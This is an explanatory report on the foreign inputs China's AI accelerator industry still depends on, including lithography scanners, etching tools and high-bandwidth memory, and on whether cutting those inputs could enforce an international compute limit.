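# Foreign dependencies that remain after a country makes its own AI chips, and whether they can enforce compute limits

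## What a country still imports after it makes its own AI chips

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, and China's leading counterpart is Huawei's Ascend line. Few countries can make such chips, and a country that learns to make them still needs imports. Its factories use foreign machines, the machines need foreign parts and engineers, and some components of the finished product may also come from abroad. A residual dependency is a foreign good or service that a country's chip industry still needs after it can fabricate accelerators at home.

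These dependencies bear on proposals for a compute limit, an agreed cap on AI computing power. The cap could apply to a single training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs), to the size of one cluster of chips, to a country's whole stock of accelerators, or to the number it makes in a year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China might check that neither is conducting a training run above an agreed size. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives general reasons for targeting compute. Outsiders can detect training because it needs physical facilities and a great deal of power,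 governments can withhold advanced chips, and operations can be counted. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but it does not cap the amount of compute they can use.

Detecting a breach of compute limits is different from stopping one. A foreign seller can refuse to deliver accelerators to a country that buys them abroad, but if the country makes its own, any leverage has to come from further up the supply chain. Leverage here means the ability to change a state's conduct by withholding or offering something it needs. China is the obvious case to study because it makes AI chips but imports much of what its chip factories use.

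### One accelerator from design to finished package

Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950DT chip for the last quarter of 2026. According to the research group Epoch AI, its two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, are about 400 square millimetres each. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold data and feed it to the logic quickly. In a chip of this type, the logic and memory rest on an interposer, usually a silicon plate with dense copper wiring that carries thousands of connections between them.

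Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, simulate and check a chip before anyone fabricates it. Huawei uses Chinese EDA tools because a US trade blacklist bars it from the products of Synopsys and Cadence, the leading American suppliers. The resulting chips are good enough to sell. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip and describes a competent design with some signs of constraint. For instance, the chip uses a single library of standard circuit blocks, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC offers two on a comparable process. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this partly to the narrower Chinese software. Other Chinese designers can still buy American EDA software, within limits that the US government set in 2022 for advanced chips.

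The logic dies come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The hardest step in making them is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026) compares photoresist to ink. SMIC prints with immersion DUV scanners, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water to sharpen the image. The densest chips in the world need EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, whose far shorter wavelength can draw finer lines in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines, and it cannot export them to China (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

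SMIC gets around the gap by splitting the work into more steps. Ahmad and Wagner infer that it makes the fins of its transistors by first printing a pattern that repeats every 128 nanometres. It then coats the sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line, which leaves two lines where there was one. Doing this twice turns each original line into four, about 32 nanometres apart. The resulting process, called N+3, packs transistors slightly more densely than TSMC's older N6, but the extra steps raise the cost and give layers more chances to misalign.

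Analysts disagree about whether that is good enough for a large accelerator. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 would produce too few working chips at data-centre size. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, and notes that the company cut each logic die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain defects. This partly addresses TechInsights' objection. Poor yields would make Chinese accelerators scarcer and more expensive, but not impossible to make.

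The scanners are mostly imported. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put Dutch firms at 79% of the world lithography market in 2024 and Japanese firms at 17%. China's main supplier had 4% even in an older class of machine for legacy chips. Chen (2026), in *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools*, reported in July that China had begun to manufacture its own immersion scanners. SMIC has tested one designed for 28-nanometre chips, which are two or more generations behind what SMIC now ships. Tom's Hardware reported that some of that scanner's parts are still foreign.

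After lithography marks the pattern, etching machines cut it into the wafer, deposition machines add very thin layers of material, and polishing machines flatten the surface. These steps are repeated dozens of times per wafer. China makes much more of its own equipment for these steps than for lithography. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2023 SMIC relied on machines from the Californian firms Applied Materials and Lam Research to produce a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei. By the end of 2025, SMIC was testing etching tools from Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, on a 7-nanometre line, according to a Reuters story in GDN Online.

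Estimates of how far China has replaced foreign chipmaking tools depend on the measure used. Chinese tools made up 35% of the equipment installed at Chinese fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share of spending was lower. The trade outlet Xinzhixun (2026), in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”*, cites figures from the research firm MIR showing that Chinese suppliers received 21% of spending on wafer fabrication equipment in 2025, with 37% in etching and 30% in cleaning. Spending is probably the better guide to dependence, because it gives full weight to the expensive machines that China cannot yet make. Chinese firms' shares of the world market are smaller still. In 2024 they held 11% of dry etching, 7% of deposition, and under 1% of atomic layer deposition, which builds films atom by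 atom for the most advanced chips, according to CSET. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found further gains in etching and deposition in 2025, while lithography remained among China's weakest segments.

Memory is the scarcest component. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) that are thinned, stacked and wired together vertically. The Chinese firms CXMT and XMC have begun to make it, but far less than Chinese chip designers want. Huawei has filled the gap with Korean memory that it stockpiled or obtained through smugglers, and will apparently continue to do so. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, even though US rules forbid both companies to sell HBM to China.

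China has long been strong in packaging, the step that joins the pieces, because foreign chip companies have for decades sent assembly work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. But much of the more advanced equipment still comes from abroad, including bonding machines from EV Group and Besi and grinding and cutting machines from Japan's DISCO. China's Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

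Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights opened several samples of Huawei's previous-generation Ascend 910C and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis, quoted by TechPowerUp, called the 910C "a global chip" that Huawei had merely designed in China. In the Ascend 950, SMIC's dies replace TSMC's, but SMIC still needs Dutch, Japanese and American machines to make them. Chinese HBM also depends on imported tools for etching, filling and bonding the stacks.

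### Buffer time and substitution time

A list of imports does not by itself show how much leverage they give. If suppliers stop delivering, production continues for a while on stockpiles and existing equipment. Call this the buffer time, B. Meanwhile the country works on a replacement of usable quality and in sufficient volume, which takes the substitution time, S. Counting both from the day of the cut, the cut reduces output only after B has run out and only until S has passed:

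effective period = S − B if S is longer than B, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a country makes 100,000 accelerators a year, and 40% of them need a foreign input. If the supply is cut off, the country has enough stocks for two years but needs five years to produce a domestic replacement. Output stays the same for the first two years, falls to 60,000 a year in years three to five, and recovers in year six. The country loses 120,000 of the 500,000 accelerators it would have made in the first five years, or 24%. It would have lost none if its stocks had lasted six years.

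Real cases are more complicated than this example. The country might ration its stock, which is enough for 80,000 accelerators, over all five years. Output would then be 76,000 a year from the start, so the shortage would begin earlier, but the total loss would be the same. Substitution is also usually partial. If domestic suppliers could meet half the need from the beginning of year four, the loss would shrink from 120,000 accelerators to 80,000.

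The most important factor is when the country began working on a replacement. If it had started three years before the cut, only two years of S would remain when deliveries stopped, B would equal S, and the cut would achieve nothing. China has already started, without waiting for a treaty crisis. American Affairs describes a network of about 2,000 companies around Huawei and a goal, attributed to its founder Ren Zhengfei, of roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Even if Huawei reached that goal, the missing 30% could include the inputs that are hardest to replace. Still, each year of such work shortens S, and Ansari warns more generally that the period in which concentrated chip manufacturing makes hardware controls practicable is ending.

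Advance warning also lengthens B. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled some 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026, which makes the buffer between one and two years. Any government that announces a cut in advance, or threatens one for long enough, should expect the other side to stockpile too.

### Parts, machines and software

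How B and S behave depends on how a factory uses the input. Chemicals, spare parts, repair visits and memory stacks are used up continuously. For goods of this kind B is simply the stock divided by yearly use, and a cut reaches existing production as soon as the shelves are empty. (A repair visit cannot be stored at all, though a factory can train its own technicians.)

If ASML stopped selling scanners to China tomorrow, the ones already installed would keep working, so the immediate effect would fall on new factories rather than current output. But a machine bought once still needs a steady supply of parts and service. Under US restrictions of 2023, Lam Research could no longer service some of its equipment in China, and the electrostatic chucks that hold the wafers in place wore out. Naura, a Chinese supplier, then developed replacements, according to the Reuters report in Daily Sabah.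 This shortened S for the chucks.

Software and know-how can be copied and are not used up, so a foreign government that cuts off supply mostly takes away updates and technical support. It cannot take back knowledge, and once one Chinese firm has mastered a technique, others can learn it. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is now licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese manufacturer, at the Chinese government's direction.

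### What suppliers can still withdraw

A sanction can cut off only inputs that foreign suppliers still deliver. Where export controls already ban the sale of an input, the supplier's government can no longer threaten to withhold it and can only offer to lift the ban as a reward.

| Input | How the factory uses it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | Bought once | Some models still on sale |
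| Bonding machines for stacked chips | Bought once | Still on sale |
| American design software | Copied | Forbidden to Huawei, open to many others |
| High-bandwidth memory | Used up | Forbidden, but smuggled in |
| EUV machines | Bought once | Forbidden |

EUV machines are the clearest example of an input that can serve only as a reward. They are an awkward reward, because a country that received them for respecting a compute limit would be better equipped to break it later. Chip design (EDA) software can serve as a reward or a threat, depending on the buyer. In 2025 the US government imposed much broader restrictions on EDA sales to China, then lifted them less than two months later in a trade deal tied to rare earths. Chinese firms that had been buying the software faced a real loss, but Huawei did not, because it was already cut off and remained so after the restrictions were lifted.

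Smuggled memory also fits neither side neatly. Washington has already banned the sale of HBM, so it cannot impose a new ban, but it could close the gap in its rules that Stan describes, which allows HBM exports when a packaging firm has bonded the memory to a weak processor. Stricter enforcement would then work much like a new sanction, as long as smugglers did not find another route.

SemiAnalysis described two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One makes advanced chips and is on a US blacklist, while the other officially runs only older processes and can import tools freely. If the two work as one factory, as SemiAnalysis believes, then machines sold for ordinary chips already help to make AI accelerators. Foreign suppliers would then have more leverage over AI chip production than the export rules suggest, but to use it they would have to stop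 sales to plants that officially have nothing to do with AI.

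## Three views on whether the leverage survives

Most of the debate about these dependencies concerns US export controls, and few participants consider a compute treaty. Their reasoning largely applies to a treaty too, since anyone enforcing one would depend on the same suppliers. But export controls are meant to keep a rival behind regardless of how it behaves, while enforcing a limit requires a threat that a government can carry out if the rival breaks the limit and withhold if it complies.

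Some people think leverage ends once a country makes its own accelerators. Others think it moves up the supply chain, to memory and lithography, and lasts for many years. A smaller group thinks it lasts only as long as the suppliers keep delivering.

### Leverage ends when a rival makes its own accelerators

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "completely nonsense" to think China would be unable to have AI chips. His main argument was that AI work can run on many chips in parallel, so a country with plenty of cheap electricity can make up for using older chips by connecting four or ten times as many. He said that Huawei had shipped millions of chips, and that China had plenty of logic dies and HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Patel objected that the newest memory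 might be almost ten times faster, and that the most advanced kinds require EUV machines. Huang replied that Huawei, as a networking company, could link more chips together instead.

He also said that China already had enough compute to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. If so, China could break a limit set at that level with chips it already owns, even if its factories were cut off. The argument is weaker for a higher limit, which China could break only with more chips than it has now. Chips may also be scarcer in China than Huang suggests. In late November, *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans as new US rules came in.

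Huang's other argument is that controls speed up substitution. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). By May 2026 he was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei (eWeek, *Jensen Huang*, 2026). In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). In written evidence to a Senate committee two days later, he made only the broader case that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. His experience also concerns accelerators, and Nvidia's loss of the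 Chinese market does not show that ASML or SK Hynix would lose their Chinese customers in the same way.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and doesn't sell chips, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he points out that Beijing wants self-sufficiency anyway. It launched a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and discourages Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products. Those companies were willing customers, so Washington helps Beijing reach its goal by cutting them off. Mueller adds that controls on chokepoints cannot work without spreading to more and more of the digital economy. The two connected SMIC buildings are an example.

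China's restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip are the best recent evidence that it will accept worse chips for the sake of independence. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions then prevented Nvidia from selling all the H200s for which it had US licences. By Patel's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C offers between a third and a half of the H200's performance, so China was turning away much better chips. But it had a domestic alternative. Where no domestic product exists, as with EUV machines, spending more shortens the wait for one only if a lack of money is delaying the work.

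Chinese commentators tend to be optimistic about how long the wait will be. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an October article in the state-run Global Times, quoted two of them. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, expects Chinese lithography equipment to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. The analyst Ma Jihua said that US restrictions had limited the supply of some advanced equipment in the short term but had not stopped Chinese progress in older types of chip or in replacing foreign machines. In December, experts in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) predicted that tougher curbs would accelerate domestic alternatives. None of this is a forecast that China will soon need no foreign machines at all.

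Among writers on AI governance, Ansari comes closest to this view, and estimates roughly how long hardware controls will remain practicable. Meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. That is about as long as Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for governments to require them. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let the rival get round them. The model therefore supports carefully calibrated controls over none.

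### Leverage moves upstream to memory and machines

Huang's remedy for weak chips is to use more of them, which requires more memory, wafers and machines. Because few suppliers can provide these inputs, some people think leverage moves upstream.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (February 2026) argues that memory remains a source of leverage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron) control 97% of HBM wafer production. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, was producing second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016. It was developing the third generation, which is three to four years behind the leaders.

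CXMT makes its memory with machines from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron. AI Frontiers cites an analysis finding that CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027, but will struggle to expand production or move to newer generations after that. So if China replaces Korean memory, leverage moves upstream, because China then depends on Dutch, American and Japanese equipment suppliers instead of Korean memory suppliers.

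AI Frontiers recommends tighter controls at each of these points. The US would press the Netherlands to ban the servicing of all ASML lithography machines in China and, if diplomacy allows, sales of the remaining immersion scanners. It would also add CXMT to the US trade blacklist and restrict the bonding equipment that future generations of HBM will probably need. AI Frontiers also recommends introducing new controls with very little warning, even if allies have not all agreed, because Chinese companies stockpiled in the months before the 2024 controls.

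Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position on what to withhold. He wrote in a July 2026 policy statement, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Patel, who told Huang he was playing devil's advocate, gave a reason to think such controls matter even if they do not last. He said China might eventually out-manufacture everyone, but it is still making 7-nanometre chips while Nvidia moves on to much denser ones, and the next few years may be critical.

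The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban all sales of immersion scanners to China. According to an opponent of the bill, its supporters think Washington must close the gap in its lithography controls now, because the controls will be irrelevant once China has its own machines. The sponsors might put it differently. If the opponent's summary is accurate, they share Huang's belief that China's position will improve with time, but conclude that the US should cut supplies sooner.

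It is less clear how long upstream leverage would last. AI Frontiers gives no end date and warns that the gap may shrink faster than expected. If CXMT stayed three to four years behind, it would match today's best memory by about 2030, so a claim that leverage will last well into the 2030s has to depend mainly on lithography. Ansari quotes the researcher Belfield's assessment that Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away", which is too wide a range for planning a treaty.

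Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, connects this view to an international agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. Barnett, who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve through export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, he would let such equipment spread only to countries likely to accept verification. Unlike AI Frontiers, he argues that if only a few factories make advanced chips, inspectors can count the chips as they leave, which is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. He classifies the loss of this ability as difficult to reverse.

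Barnett also notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. That remark is about an entirely new way of making chips without giant factories, so it is not evidence of how long China will take to copy existing machines.

If governments followed the upstream view and banned all the exports that AI Frontiers lists, China would probably make fewer chips, which might make a limit easier to maintain. But governments could then no longer enforce the limit by threatening to cut off those exports. They could only offer them as a reward, as with EUV machines.

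### Leverage lasts only while supply continues

In November, @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer with 30 years in the business, argued against the MATCH Act in *Lithography War* on the grounds that "Time is Washington's friend." Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's, the engineer writes, but still cannot get them into advanced factories. A Chinese newcomer would face the same barrier as long as ASML was allowed to sell some of its machines in China, and the chips that China can make with those machines would gradually become obsolete. A complete cut-off would remove that barrier, and Chinese engineers would be free to take apart and study the about 350 ASML scanners China already has.

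The engineer @lithos_graphein promises alternative export rules that would limit Chinese production of advanced logic and memory chips while keeping Western lithography machines dominant.

ASML agrees about the effect of a ban. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report that Zhang cites. ASML has its own reason to oppose a ban, because it expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. The Dutch government still lets the company sell older immersion machines in China, under informal agreements with Washington.

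In the earlier formula, this view makes the substitution time S depend on whether the cut happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would need ten years to replace ASML's scanners if its factories could keep buying them, because few would choose a worse domestic machine. A ban would make every factory a customer for the domestic version and cut the time to five years. If the installed scanners could run for two years without ASML's help, the ban would reduce output for three years (5 − 2) rather than eight (10 − 2). After that, the Dutch government would have no leverage left. If it held back, it could keep the threat of a ban for up to ten years, although the threat would weaken as Chinese toolmakers improved. Someone could therefore believe that leverage over lithography is strong and still oppose using it.

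The argument depends on Chinese factories continuing to prefer ASML's scanners for as long as they can get them. According to AI Frontiers, the US allowed H200 sales partly on similar reasoning, that Chinese companies with access to American chips would not want inferior Chinese ones. Beijing then restricted the purchases, and it could overrule its chip factories too. It may find this harder with scanners, since a buyer can make up for weak accelerators by using more of them, while a poor scanner lowers the yield of a whole production line. Still, if Beijing already expects a ban, it has most of the motive to replace ASML now, and continued sales may not slow it much.

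### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how long China's stocks of foreign memory and machines will last. Huawei's shrinking memory stockpile supports the upstream view, but the machines in Chinese factories could last much longer. The strength of a servicing ban as a threat depends on whether the scanners would fail within months or Chinese technicians could keep them running for years.

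Forecasts of how fast substitutes will arrive differ even more. @lithos_graphein rejects estimates that China will be able to make the banned immersion scanners by 2030, but Xiang expects a competitive industry to emerge between 2028 and 2030. They may be forecasting different things. Chinese scanners could be good enough to sell to makers of ordinary chips long before they are good enough, or numerous enough, to replace ASML's machines in making accelerators.

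Even a long and painful loss of production might not enforce a limit. Huang thinks China has already passed the threshold of compute it needs, whereas Patel argued that any additional compute helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. Their disagreement matters more for a cap on the size of a single training run, which existing chips might be enough to break, than for a cap on yearly chip production, which a supply cut affects directly.

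The last disagreement is about whether governments would act. AI Frontiers complains that diplomacy has repeatedly weakened controls on chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* suggests that Congress should set the controls, because a president could then tell Xi Jinping that he had no power to lift them, and China would be less likely to retaliate by withholding rare earths. That might make it easier to cut off supplies. But the president also couldn't offer to lift the controls in return for compliance, and a treaty would need both the ability to cut off supplies and the ability to offer to restore them.

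## High-bandwidth memory and chip stacking

Memory is the only one of these dependencies whose supply is already being cut. The US government announced its ban on selling HBM to China in December 2024. The two years since give some indication of how long Chinese stocks last and how quickly Chinese suppliers can replace Korean ones.

### Building a stack

An HBM stack starts as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary memory used in phones and servers. Etching machines cut thousands of narrow holes into each wafer, and deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power between layers. The factory then glues the wafer to a rigid carrier first, so that it doesn't crack, and grinds it down to tens of micrometres. It cuts the wafer into dies, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that handles traffic to the processor,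 and joins the layers with tiny bumps of solder.

Every layer in a stack has to work, so small failure rates multiply. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At 96% per layer, 72% of eight-layer stacks work. At 84% per layer, 25% of eight-layer stacks and 12% of twelve-layer stacks work. These eight-layer figures are close to the yields in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), which were around 70% at SK Hynix and 20% to 30% at CXMT. Some of CXMT's failures may have causes other than stacking, but a fairly modest weakness at each layer would be enough to explain them.

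The generations of HBM, from slowest to fastest, are HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. Samsung was expanding its HBM4 sales in July 2026, while CXMT was still trying to get HBM3 and HBM3E into production.

### What slow memory costs

A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each of the model's weights that it reads from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, so it spends most of the time calculating. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token.

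Suppose a chip holds 100 gigabytes of weights and must read all of them to generate each token in a conversation. If its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, each reading takes 25 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to 40 tokens per second. At 1.6 terabytes per second, each reading takes 62.5 milliseconds and the limit falls to 16 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic would not raise these limits. An operator can use the chip more efficiently by serving many conversations from the same reading, but the limit on each conversation remains.

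According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT share the same logic dies, but the 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill. The letters DT stand for decode and training, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), so Huawei assigns training to the chips with faster memory.

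### Where the memory in Huawei's 2026 chips comes from

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the company's memory supply. For each source of memory, it works out how much Huawei can get, which chip that memory fits and how many of those chips it would supply. The total for 2026 is about 1.5 million accelerators, up from 800,000 in 2025.

| Source of memory | Chip | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
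| Chinese memory slower than HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, mostly from the 2024 stockpile | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

About 510,000 of these chips, a third of the total, depend on foreign memory, and they provide roughly 43% of Huawei's compute this year. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's peak arithmetic performance with that of Nvidia's H100. A 950 of either kind counts as about half an H100, which leaves some 340,000 H100-equivalents for the 910Cs, or about 0.8 each. Nvidia's output in 2026 will be about 23 million H100-equivalents on the same measure.

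Some rows are much better supported than others. The 750,000 figure comes from press reports of Huawei's shipping plans. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something other than HBM, partly from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The smuggling estimate is the weakest, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It is the unusual revenue of two companies suspected of smuggling, divided by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, but that is little evidence of where the memory came from.

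### How long the stockpile lasted

According to AI Frontiers, the US government signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming, and in that time Huawei and the internet company Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung. Chinese buyers acquired another 7 million in the month between the announcement and the date the rules took effect. AI Frontiers values those 7 million at a little over $1 billion, or about $150 a stack. At that price, all 13 million stacks may have cost around $2 billion, which is cheap for a reserve that kept most of China's advanced chip production going through 2025.

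Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used them in about 300,000 of its older Ascend 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C, with eight each. Since a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, that took 7.6 million stacks:

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million.

The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for another 280,000 working 910Cs, or five to six months of production at the 2025 rate. Using smuggled memory during 2025 had saved enough stock for another 150,000 chips, or about three more months. The controls took effect in January 2025. Counted from then, the buffer comes to about a year and a half without smuggling and a little over 20 months with it. The 80% share of the stock is an assumption, and the buffer would be shorter if other companies held more.

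The stockpile also became less useful as chip designs changed. It consisted largely of 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, which fit the 910C but are too small and slow for the 950DT. To use them up, Huawei has to keep making its older chip. A country preparing to break a compute limit could stockpile memory too, but it would commit part of its future production to today's designs.

### Smuggled memory

With the stockpile nearly gone, smuggling has become more important and more expensive. A broker in Shenzhen, quoted by Stan, said that an HBM3E unit that cost several hundred dollars a year ago now costs about $4,000. Many stacks crack or warp in transit. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory, which suggests that it lacks a secure supply.

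Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much high-bandwidth memory is smuggled. The report that Stan summarises relies on anonymous dealers and gives no data on shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. In February, AI Frontiers cited the research firm SemiAnalysis's judgement that the authorities had contained an earlier wave of smuggling, so the trade has either revived or never stopped.

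The price rise casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack would cost $360, which fits the price the broker remembered from a year ago. At $4,000, the same stack costs $167 per gigabyte. If the suspected companies charged close to that, their revenue would represent about a tenth as much memory, and the table's figure of 80,000 chips would be far too high. Other smugglers may not appear in those companies' accounts, and including them would raise the estimate.

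Smuggling probably cannot replace buying HBM on the open market. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which Huawei gets ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese factories. That would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI considers the scenario implausible, and the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. At the price the broker quoted, it would cost several hundred billion dollars. However, part of the recent price rise comes from a worldwide memory shortage, and smuggling will get easier if that shortage ends.

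### When Chinese HBM arrives in volume

For about a year, optimistic reports have described CXMT as close to mass-producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* (Han and Li, October 2025) reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. Digital Today later described a plan to mass-produce HBM3 by the end of 2026, using 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of CXMT's capacity. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expected half as many wafers.

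Other reports described delays. CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The packaging company JCET had a design for HBM3E packages but could not manufacture them itself.

CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities by the end of August, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). In October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In testing, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and it would cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT was going ahead because its customers could not get enough memory elsewhere. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers had raised their prices by 20% to 50%. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite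 low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) also connects the decision to restrictions on the equipment CXMT needs to expand.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), dated 7 December, describes CXMT as making limited amounts, but its other details had already been reported in October. Chinese HBM production at the end of 2026 is therefore small-scale, and most of the output is wasted. Tom's Hardware's earlier *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production, which now looks more realistic than 2026.

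Huawei is nevertheless delivering the 950DT. The first cluster built with it began operating in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Downing notes that Huawei ships the memory as its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. It could come from CXMT and XMC or be smuggled Korean memory. If it is Korean, China still depends on foreign memory more than Huawei's product names suggest.

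Huawei plans to release its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory, ServerNews reports. That is twice as much as the largest 950DT has, so a given supply of memory will fill half as many chips. Huawei plans to use Korean memory in most 960DTs, which suggests that it does not expect CXMT to be ready in time.

#### Two estimates for 2026

In February, AI Frontiers gave a more optimistic estimate that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips. These figures are consistent only if "dies" means complete stacks. With eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield, 7 million stacks would be enough for 612,500 chips (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8). Seven million single dies, at eight per stack, would be enough for fewer than 80,000.

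Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei chips is about 40% of AI Frontiers', and the gap in memory stacks is larger because a 950DT needs only four. At an 80% packaging yield, the 240,000 chips would take 1.2 million stacks. Adding other companies' share brings national production to around 1.5 million stacks, less than a quarter of AI Frontiers' figure.

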